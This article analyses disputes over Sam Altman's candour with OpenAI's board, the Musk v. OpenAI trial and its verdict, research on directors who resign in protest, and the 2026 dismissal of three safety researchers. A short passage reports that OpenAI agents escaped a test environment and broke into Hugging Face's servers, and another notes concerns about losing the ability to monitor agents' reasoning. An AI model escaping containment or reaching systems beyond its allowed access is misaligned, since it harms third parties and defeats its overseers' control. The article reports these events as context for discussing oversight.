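| Altman withheld information and lied about his investments to hide conflicts of interest from the board | Denied | Whether he withheld anything without meaning to hide a conflict |
| Altman controls the Startup Fund and stands to profit from its association with OpenAI | Denied | Whether he should have told the directors when he did own it |
| According to press reports, the board fired Altman for misrepresenting events and lying to obstruct oversight | No knowledge of unidentified reports; otherwise denied | Which statements to the board were true |
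| The board's mix of academics and policy experts was deliberate and ensured that the mission came before profit | Admitted that the 2023 board's composition reflected deliberation and commitment to the mission; otherwise denied | Whether the board pursued the mission well |
| Altman handpicked a new board that lacked expertise in AI governance | Denied | How far he influenced the choice |

The third response is the company's clearest formal denial that Altman lied to his directors, and it goes further than Taylor's statement to the podcast. But it has little value as evidence, because lawyers write these responses to make the other side prove its case, and the denial is not sworn testimony from someone who was there.

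OpenAI could also flatly deny an allegation while agreeing with much of it. Altman had given up the Startup Fund by March 2024, so a year later OpenAI could deny that he "controls" it without disputing anything Toner had said. The last allegation in the table combines a claim about who chose the directors with a claim about their qualifications. Altman had reportedly proposed the new board's first three members, but OpenAI could have denied the allegation because it thought the new directors were well qualified.

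The fourth response helps Toner a little. Some employees had portrayed the directors who fired Altman as incompetent or hostile to the company. In court, OpenAI accepted that the board's membership that year reflected a commitment to the nonprofit's purpose. (It added that the same was true of the new board.)

### Altman under cross-examination

On 12 May 2026, Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Altman whether he always told the truth. "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not," Altman replied, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Nearly any honest person would have to say the same. When Molo put it to him that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," Bloomberg Government reported.

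Altman was less direct when asked whether he had misled people in business. He first said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo told him that was not the question and asked again. Altman replied, "I do not think so," according to DW.

Molo then named four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it. He may have deliberately avoided the earlier testimony, as many people would, but his answer is only a general denial.

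Altman refused to concede that the directors had fired him for lying. He attributed the firing to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", as SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted him. The last few words closely match the "breakdown in trust" in OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review. The judge had kept the review itself from the jury, but Altman gave the jurors something like its main conclusion as his own opinion.

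"Misunderstandings" explains some of the incidents better than others. Altman could have misunderstood which additions to GPT-4 the Deployment Safety Board had approved, or what OpenAI's general counsel thought about GPT-4 Turbo. But the directors complained that he had told them nothing about the launch of ChatGPT, the test in India or the ownership of the Startup Fund, so in those cases there was no statement to misunderstand. He might have had good reasons for not telling them, such as thinking that a matter was too small to report, but that would be a different explanation. The word fits least well with his alleged claim that McCauley wanted Toner to resign, because McCauley says she never expressed that view.

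Altman also said that one of his conditions for returning was that the old board be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". He was setting terms for the board that was supposed to oversee him, although any chief executive would want such a change after that week, and he could hardly have worked with directors who thought him a liar.

Molo pointed out that Altman now headed both the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the company it oversees, and asked whether he could fire himself if he stepped out of line. After resisting the question, Altman said, "I have no present intent of doing so." The exchange was a little unfair, since the Foundation's directors could still dismiss him. But like their predecessors, they would have to judge Altman while relying on him for much of what they know about the company.

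The judge quickly stopped Molo when he tried to bring up the New Yorker's profile of Altman, according to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*. The jurors were meant to judge Altman's honesty from witness testimony rather than a magazine's conclusions.

### What Taylor told the jury

Taylor had begun his testimony the day before. He told the jurors that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members" and had grown OpenAI beyond his expectations, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He had said much the same in the Economist, but his 2026 testimony carried more weight because he was under oath and had worked with Altman for two and a half years instead of six months.

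Taylor also gave the example of OpenAI's 2024 content and technology deal with Reddit, the social media company in which Altman holds a stake. He testified that Altman had recused himself from approving the deal and got involved only to "bring down the temperature" when the negotiations seemed to be heading for a lawsuit. Altman therefore did not stay out of the deal entirely. But Taylor knew about both the stake and the intervention, while the old directors knew less about Altman's involvement in the Startup Fund.

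The judge had excluded the review, so Taylor could not use the company's main argument from 2024. He could vouch for Altman's conduct since November 2023, but he had not been on the board during any of the incidents Toner described.

Taylor was still chairman of both the company's board and the Foundation at the time, according to Wang. Summers, his co-author in 2024, had resigned as a director in November 2025.

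### How OpenAI challenged the old directors

Toner and McCauley testified on video, so OpenAI's lawyers could not question them in front of the jury. The company's side mainly tried to show that the old board had acted badly. Toner had conceded that Altman never got a chance to respond, and other witnesses harshly criticized how the directors handled his firing.

Nadella called the firing "amateur city" and said he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour that had supposedly caused it. This is a fair criticism of directors who expected OpenAI's largest partner to accept their decision. But Nadella had a stake in the dispute. Microsoft was a defendant in the case, and one of the directors' complaints concerned a test it had run in India without the required approval. Nadella also acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for the board after Altman's return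 and had vetoed at least two, though he described Microsoft's input as suggestions.

Sutskever's criticism is more telling because he had voted for the firing. He supported OpenAI on how the directors acted, faulting his fellow directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good". But he supported Toner on the reason for the firing, testifying that an "environment where executives don't have the correct information" does not help an organisation reach any grand goal. According to Wang, he described the attempt as a "Hail Mary", an American football term for a desperate long pass.

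With Shivon Zilis, the lawyers instead attacked her loyalty. They showed the jury a text message from 2018, before she became a director, in which she asked Musk whether she should stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing". They also alleged that while she was on the board, she knew of Musk's plan for a competitor before the public did. If that is true, she withheld something important from her fellow directors, which is close to what she accused Altman of doing. It makes her a weaker witness, but Toner and McCauley had said independently that nobody told the board about ChatGPT's launch.

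None of these challenges shows that an incident did not happen, but OpenAI's lawyers may have had little reason to try to show that. Musk's claims were about whether the company had betrayed a charitable trust, and a jury could have accepted all of Toner's testimony and still rejected those claims. Lawyers with limited time tend to attack what could lose them the case, so OpenAI's failure to rebut Toner point by point is not an admission that she was right.

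### Musk's part in the evidence

Much of this testimony became public through a lawsuit by Musk, who has an interest in damaging OpenAI. He founded xAI, a direct competitor, in March 2023. In February 2025 he led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and OpenAI's board unanimously refused. His lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to portray Altman as untrustworthy, and Axios noted that they mixed it with older criticism from earlier in Altman's career.

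Musk had also been careless about such accusations before. In its filing, OpenAI said that on the day it agreed to take Altman back, Musk shared an anonymous letter accusing Altman and Brockman of a "disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation", and commented that the concerns seemed "worth investigating". The letter purportedly came from disgruntled employees, but according to OpenAI it was widely recognised as a hoax.

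Musk's motives do not make the sworn testimony false. Murati was describing her own conversation with Altman, and her account is as reliable as if a regulator had asked for it. But the testimony is selective, because Musk's lawyers had no reason to look for occasions when Altman had volunteered bad news to the directors, or for a former director who had found him perfectly open. Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd were on the board when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and left before the firing, so they would be useful witnesses on what Altman usually told the board.

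The selection also favours Altman in one respect. Musk had the money and the motive to look for proof that Altman had lied, and court orders gave him access to OpenAI's documents about the firing. Yet no exhibit described in the press coverage shows that Altman knew something he told the directors about a safety review was false. Such a document could still exist, but Musk's lawyers would surely have used it if they had found it.

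### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jury's role was advisory, so the final decision was hers. The jurors never said whether Musk or Altman was telling the truth, although an AP report that Wang carried during the trial had said they would.

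All of Musk's claims depended on whether he had sued in time. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the limit was three years and that the jurors did not rule on the merits of his complaint. They found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He sued in August 2024.

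Some of the coverage made this sound like a broader victory. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reported that the jury had found Altman and Brockman "not liable". That describes the result correctly, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the jurors had examined the two men's conduct and approved of it. The same article reported that the judge dismissed the claims "as untimely".

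Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled Toner's complaint, because the jurors would not have had to decide whether Altman told the truth about three additions to GPT-4. To decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust, they would have had to consider what Musk gave, what the founders promised him and what they did with the money. They might have used the directors' testimony in judging whether to believe Altman on those points.

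Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS News' *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. Bloomberg Law headlined its report *Musk v. Altman Fight Heads to Appeal With Core Claims Untested*. The judge thought he would struggle, because when he learned of OpenAI's plans is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", DW reported. If Musk won the appeal, he would get another chance to argue about the charitable trust, but no court would have to rule on whether Altman had misinformed his board.

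## How to weigh what a departing overseer says

Without a court ruling or a published finding from WilmerHale, outsiders have to judge Altman's candour from what former insiders say. They face the same problem whenever a director, auditor or safety official leaves an organisation and then criticises it.

Few people hear what a chief executive tells a board, and current directors usually want to keep disputes private. Anyone who refuses on principle to believe departing directors will rarely learn that an executive has misled a board, even if it happens often.

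Directors owe their organisation confidentiality, and the duty may continue after they leave. When a former director makes a vague accusation, she may have details that she isn't free to give, or she may have none. Outsiders can't tell which until she has to answer questions under oath. Toner added a good deal at that point, whereas a critic with no details would have had little to add.

Hindsight is harder to detect, because a critic can be sincere and still read later events into earlier ones. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, Toner repeated that she had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and said it showed how fast AI companies make decisions under competitive pressure. In her deposition, she had drawn a different lesson from this, that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Haste and unwillingness could both have played a part, but much of the competitive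 pressure came after ChatGPT's success. Readers can accept the fact, which Toner has reported consistently, and treat both lessons as her opinion.

A critic also chooses her examples. Suppose a chief executive makes 300 factual statements to his board over two years and gets 1% of them wrong through carelessness. Someone who collects only the errors will have three examples, and nobody could tell from the list whether he was careless or lying. So the total number of statements matters. On safety reviews, the small total counts against Altman. OpenAI had few formal safety processes, so he can't have made hundreds of statements to the directors about them, and even two wrong ones would be a poor record.

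### Tests a reader can apply

It helps to begin by asking how the speaker knows each part of the claim. "He told us the panel had approved it" and "the panel had not approved it" are separate claims, and a person who can vouch for the first often can't vouch for the second. Sutskever's memo looked much weaker after OpenAI's lawyer asked him for the source of each item.

A claim with a date, a name and a document attached deserves more weight than a general one, partly because the person making it runs a greater risk of being proved wrong. This is the idea of the costly signal from Toner's own paper, and it applies to critics as well as companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had given up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant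 what he said, but he could still be mistaken.

Records from the time are useful because nobody could have written them with the later quarrel in mind. Murati put her complaints about Altman's management in writing more than a year before the firing, so she can't have invented them to justify it. A file compiled to get someone dismissed is less useful, even if every page is genuine.

Confirmation is strongest when it comes from someone who would rather not give it, as with Microsoft's admission about the test in India. Directors who compared notes and then voted together can confirm what each of them heard, but their shared opinion of Altman should be weighed more like one opinion than four.

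The last thing to weigh is the company's reply. A company with a record that contradicts the accuser can usually produce it, or at least say that it exists, so a blanket denial is less convincing. When a company disputes something the critic never said, as OpenAI did by citing a finding about product safety, it hasn't answered the complaint. But even a company in the right may say very little because it has lawyers and employees to consider, so a thin reply shouldn't count for much against it.

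A claim can fail one of these tests and still be true. For example, the records needed to check it are often confidential. A lack of first-hand knowledge is the most damaging failure, because even an honest, specific and brave witness can repeat someone else's mistake.

### The rule for listed companies

Some of this evidence would exist automatically if OpenAI had been a publicly traded company. Publicly traded American companies must file a notice called Form 8-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when something important happens between their regular reports. They generally have four business days to file, according to the law firm Weil (2023).

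Item 5.02 of the form requires a company to report when a director resigns or refuses to stand for re-election because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and when the board removes a director for cause. MDF Law's *How to Read and Understand a SEC Form 8-K as a Shareholder* explains that the company must also include any letter the director has written about the departure.

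The rule used to be much weaker. From 1979, a company had to disclose a director's disagreement only if the director described it in a letter and asked the company to publish it. Since 23 August 2004, a company has had to disclose the disagreement if one of its officers knows that it was why the director resigned. The SEC had proposed this stricter rule in 1978, dropped it when companies objected, and revived it after Enron collapsed.

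None of this applied to OpenAI in 2023. According to its heading, the SEC's *Form 8-K* is a report under section 13 or 15(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, so it binds companies that must report to the SEC. OpenAI was privately held, and the nonprofit on whose board Toner sat had no shareholders to inform.

If the rule had applied, Toner could have written a letter when she left, and OpenAI would have had to publish it within days. The public would have had her complaints in writing from November 2023, before the podcast, the lawsuit and two years of argument. The rule might not have worked this well in practice, because she left as part of a settlement and OpenAI could have described her departure as an agreed change in the board's membership.

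Experience with listed companies suggests the second outcome is more likely. In *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, Eckstein and Granov (2024) reviewed 54,404 Form 8-K filings made from 2016 to 2024 by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. They found 3,825 resignations by directors and senior executives, of which the companies attributed four, about 0.1%, to a disagreement.

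Some of the other 3,821 people surely had disagreements too. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company mentioned no disagreement in its filing. According to later reports, he was frustrated by how much effort Meta was spending on the metaverse and had raised his concerns at a recent board meeting. Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer after less than a month without citing any concerns. According to later reports, he felt that executives, including Musk, had ignored his worries about taking the company private.

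Eckstein and Granov explain why directors keep quiet. Two Delaware court decisions left directors unsure whether resigning in protest could breach their duties. Directors who complain get a reputation as troublemakers and are offered fewer board seats, and those who own shares lose money if the price falls. Companies keep quiet to avoid lawsuits and the SEC's attention. In the rare cases where a company did report a disagreement, it was often already public.

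The 0.1% figure doesn't show how often directors speak out without a good reason, so it can't establish that a director who speaks out has one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of companies have a serious hidden problem. If 1.5% of departing directors complain publicly at those companies and 0.03% do so elsewhere, the overall rate is about 0.1%, and a public complaint raises the chance of a serious problem from 5% to just over 70%. If the rate is 0.1% at every company, a complaint is no evidence of a problem. We learn almost nothing from silence in either case, since even in the first it lowers the chance only from 5% to 4.9%. So the fact that a director left OpenAI without complaining publicly is very weak evidence that they had nothing to complain about.

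### What happens at companies whose directors complain

Finance researchers have studied what kinds of companies directors leave in protest. Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, searched the Wall Street Journal and a news database for outside directors who announced their resignations between 1990 and 2003. They ended up with 52 announcements, involving 69 directors, and compared the companies involved with 52 randomly chosen companies where an outside director had left without an announcement in the press.

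Half of the 52 announcements cited a lack of time or a similar personal reason. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflicts. Most of these involved investigations or lawsuits, poor results, a sale of the director's shares, or complaints about management, but about seven gave no reason. The researchers counted those as conflicts because investors tended to react badly to such announcements.

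The companies in the conflict group had smaller boards with fewer outsiders, and their chief executives were more likely to chair the board. Their sales and operating income had fallen in the year before the resignation. Their accruals had risen, which can be a sign that managers are using accounting entries to inflate profits. The directors who left tended to be finance professionals in their mid-fifties who had served on the audit or pay committee, so they still had long careers to protect and would have been embarrassed by bad accounts.

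Share prices fell by 3.1% more than expected over the three days around a conflict announcement. In the following six months, these companies' shares did better than the market, and the companies replaced senior managers more often. Dewally and Peck concluded that directors complain in public to protect their reputations, and that the complaints nevertheless push boards to act. They acknowledged that share prices may simply have recovered after a bad run, and that in some cases the departing director may have been the one blocking change.

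The directors in the study were protecting their reputations, and on the whole they were leaving companies with real problems. This is useful for judging Toner because sceptics often argue that a critic with that motive can't be believed. However, Dewally and Peck measured the health of the companies, not the truth of what the directors said about them. A director may blame the chief executive for a decline that was partly the director's own fault.

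Agrawal and Chen (2017) studied disputes directly in *Boardroom brawls*. Gerdes reported on an earlier draft in a University of Alabama article, also titled *Boardroom Brawls*. They had found about 1,100 director resignations that came with a letter and identified 181 that resulted from a dispute, all between 1995 and 2006. Share prices fell significantly on the news, and fell further when the departing director was an insider. The companies performed poorly for up to a year before and after the dispute, and were at higher risk of losing their stock exchange listing.

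Agrawal and Chen found that directors who had joined recently were more likely to be in a dispute, as were entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and investment bankers. Asked whether strong personalities were more prone to start these disputes, Agrawal said "Probably," which supports the view that some boardroom fights are about temperament. He also said that companies tend to disclose the minimum the rules require, while resigning directors often don't hold back. So in an exchange like the one between Toner and OpenAI, a detailed accusation and a short, general reply are normal, and the contrast is not a sign of guilt.

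The 2004 rule change evidently brought more disputes into the open. Dewally and Peck noted that more than 42% of the 168 cases in a draft of Agrawal and Chen's paper dated from 2005 and 2006, the last two of the twelve years it covered. Disputes themselves probably didn't become that much more common in that time.

Departures can be informative even when nobody gives a reason. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, companies performed worse and were more likely to have to correct their published earnings.

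This research applies poorly to OpenAI. Its sales were growing fast in 2023, so it had none of the financial problems that the studies measured. Toner also gave up her seat in a settlement after trying and failing to remove the chief executive, rather than resigning in protest, so she probably had a stronger personal grievance than most of the directors in the studies. The research justifies taking a protesting director seriously, but it can't show whether Toner was right.

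### Three dismissals in October 2026

A newer dispute at OpenAI shows how the same tests apply to people lower down in the company. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October it confirmed that it had parted with three people and said they had mishandled sensitive information. A week later the three published an open letter and gave their own accounts on X.

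In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for them, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation.

KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, set out what each of them said.

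| Former employee | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | He got no details, and nothing in writing |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had once needed the access for work and could not get IT to remove it |

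Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced a post in which Korbak added that talking to METR had been his job. He had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason he was fired. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the letter said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

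OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement, which Financial Express printed in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that an investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that the company generally keeps employment matters private. OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had broken its policies more than once.

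All three can report first-hand what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them, but they aren't in a position to know why it did so, and Korbak was careful to call his explanation a belief. Their claim that the stated reason was a pretext is about other people's motives, as were Toner's most contested claims about Altman.

Wang's account is somewhat more credible because it is awkward for her. OpenAI's public statements had not accused anyone of reading an executive's email, so she could have left out that damaging allegation. Balesni also took a small risk by publicly inviting OpenAI to write to the three of them with its specific concerns, since the company can now easily do so if it has a strong case.

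METR could say whether Korbak or Balesni gave it anything improper, but it declined to comment to NPR. It has reason to be cautious because it depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI presumably has written findings from its investigation, which would be the best record of what happened.

OpenAI's denial was more direct than its 2024 answer to Toner because it addressed the motive its critics alleged. But OpenAI gave no details and spent much of the statement agreeing with the letter. The three had asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and let its safety researchers talk openly with outsiders. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi pointed out that OpenAI would have endorsed those requests whether or not it meant to honour them. Agreement on policy also has no bearing on whether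 the dismissals were fair.

The company has a reasonable case. More than a thousand employees of AI companies, including Wang, had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development, and presumably most of them still have their jobs, so speaking out can't have been enough by itself to get someone dismissed. An employer may also have good legal reasons not to describe a former employee's misconduct in public. An outsider couldn't tell from what both sides had published by 9 October whether OpenAI had punished three critics or dismissed three people who had broken its rules.

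### What a director knows and what an employee knows

An employee who works on safety can know whether a test took place, what it found and whether the company released the model anyway, but she will rarely know what the chief executive told the directors about it. Directors usually know what he told them but not what happened with the test. Proving that a chief executive gave his board a false assurance about a safety review therefore requires evidence from both directors and safety staff. McCauley could testify that Altman had not told the directors about the test in India, while Campbell could explain how the test looked to someone who worked on safety.

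Korbak is in a similar position to Campbell. He dealt with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack and could describe what they asked for and what OpenAI gave them. But he couldn't say what Altman told the board about the attack unless somebody told him.

Directors and employees also risk different things by talking. A chief executive can lobby to remove a director, as Altman did with Toner, but can't simply dismiss her, while an employee can be fired immediately. Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Many employees own shares in the company, which gives them a financial reason to stay quiet that OpenAI's independent directors didn't have. But directors have more power to find things out. A director can ask for the record of a safety review, so if she complains that she was misinformed, it is fair to ask whether she tried to check. It would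 be unreasonable to ask that of a researcher who has no right to see the board's papers.

How someone left matters too, because a person the company has just dismissed has an obvious grievance. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, had resigned shortly before the dismissals and criticised the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic. He left by choice, so wounded pride is a less likely explanation for his criticism.

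### Ways around the chief executive

Since the firing, OpenAI has set up or promised several channels that could let its directors rely less on what the chief executive tells them.

The oldest is the anonymous whistleblower hotline that OpenAI announced in March 2024 for its employees and contractors. It filled a gap, since Transformer, citing the Washington Post, noted that staff had had no confidential way to give information to the WilmerHale review. But a hotline can only pass on an allegation, which someone with access to the records must then check. OpenAI did not say in the announcement who would receive the reports, and by October 2026 there was no public information on how often staff used the line or whether any report had reached the directors.

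Anonymity also protects people only when several of them could have made the report. If Murati had used a hotline in 2023 to complain about what Altman said about the legal department, Altman could have immediately guessed that the complaint was hers. Employees who approach the board openly take a bigger risk. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024, reportedly for allegedly leaking information. He says this was a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board.

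A committee of directors can do more, because it can demand documents and question staff without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and Fan and Nguyen have proposed that corporate law require AI start-ups to have a similar board-level committee. Such a committee could check whether a model had passed its review by reading the decision. But if it sees only executives' summaries, it is no better placed than the old board was.

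Much of the committee's information probably comes from the Safety Advisory Group. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company had put all its safety governance under this group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group's members understand the models far better than part-time directors do, but they work for the company whose decisions they review.

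Both bodies still existed in October 2026, when the three dismissed researchers addressed their letter to them and to the board. The directors therefore received an account that no executive had filtered. They could also read the file of OpenAI's internal investigation, which nobody outside the company can do. OpenAI's reply came from its research leaders, who did not say whether any director had looked at the case.

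Outside evaluators can check more than either a hotline or a committee, as METR and Redwood showed after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI gave them six days at its offices and let them examine internal records. They revealed in their report how large the attack was and how badly the agents behaved. Evaluators with that access could check whether a model went through a required review before people used it. They would not know what the chief executive told the board about it unless they could see the board's papers or report directly to the directors.

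On 12 September 2026, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Four weeks later OpenAI was still finalising the contracts and said it would announce details within weeks, so the main safeguard was not yet in place. The October dismissals also exposed a weakness in it. OpenAI decides whom to invite and what to show them, and evaluators rely on employees to explain what they are looking at. If staff come to believe that talking to METR can cost them their jobs, evaluators will learn less, whatever the contracts allow. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whether or not the company treated the researchers fairly.

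Toner's own proposals go in the same direction. She told SRF that hardly anyone currently controls the AI companies. She called on them to disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see, and to let independent auditors test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim.

In the winter of 2022, Toner could have asked an auditor of that kind which additions to GPT-4 the Deployment Safety Board had approved. The auditor would have been less help with her other complaints, because someone who tests AI systems has no particular reason to find out who owns an investment fund or what one director allegedly said about another.
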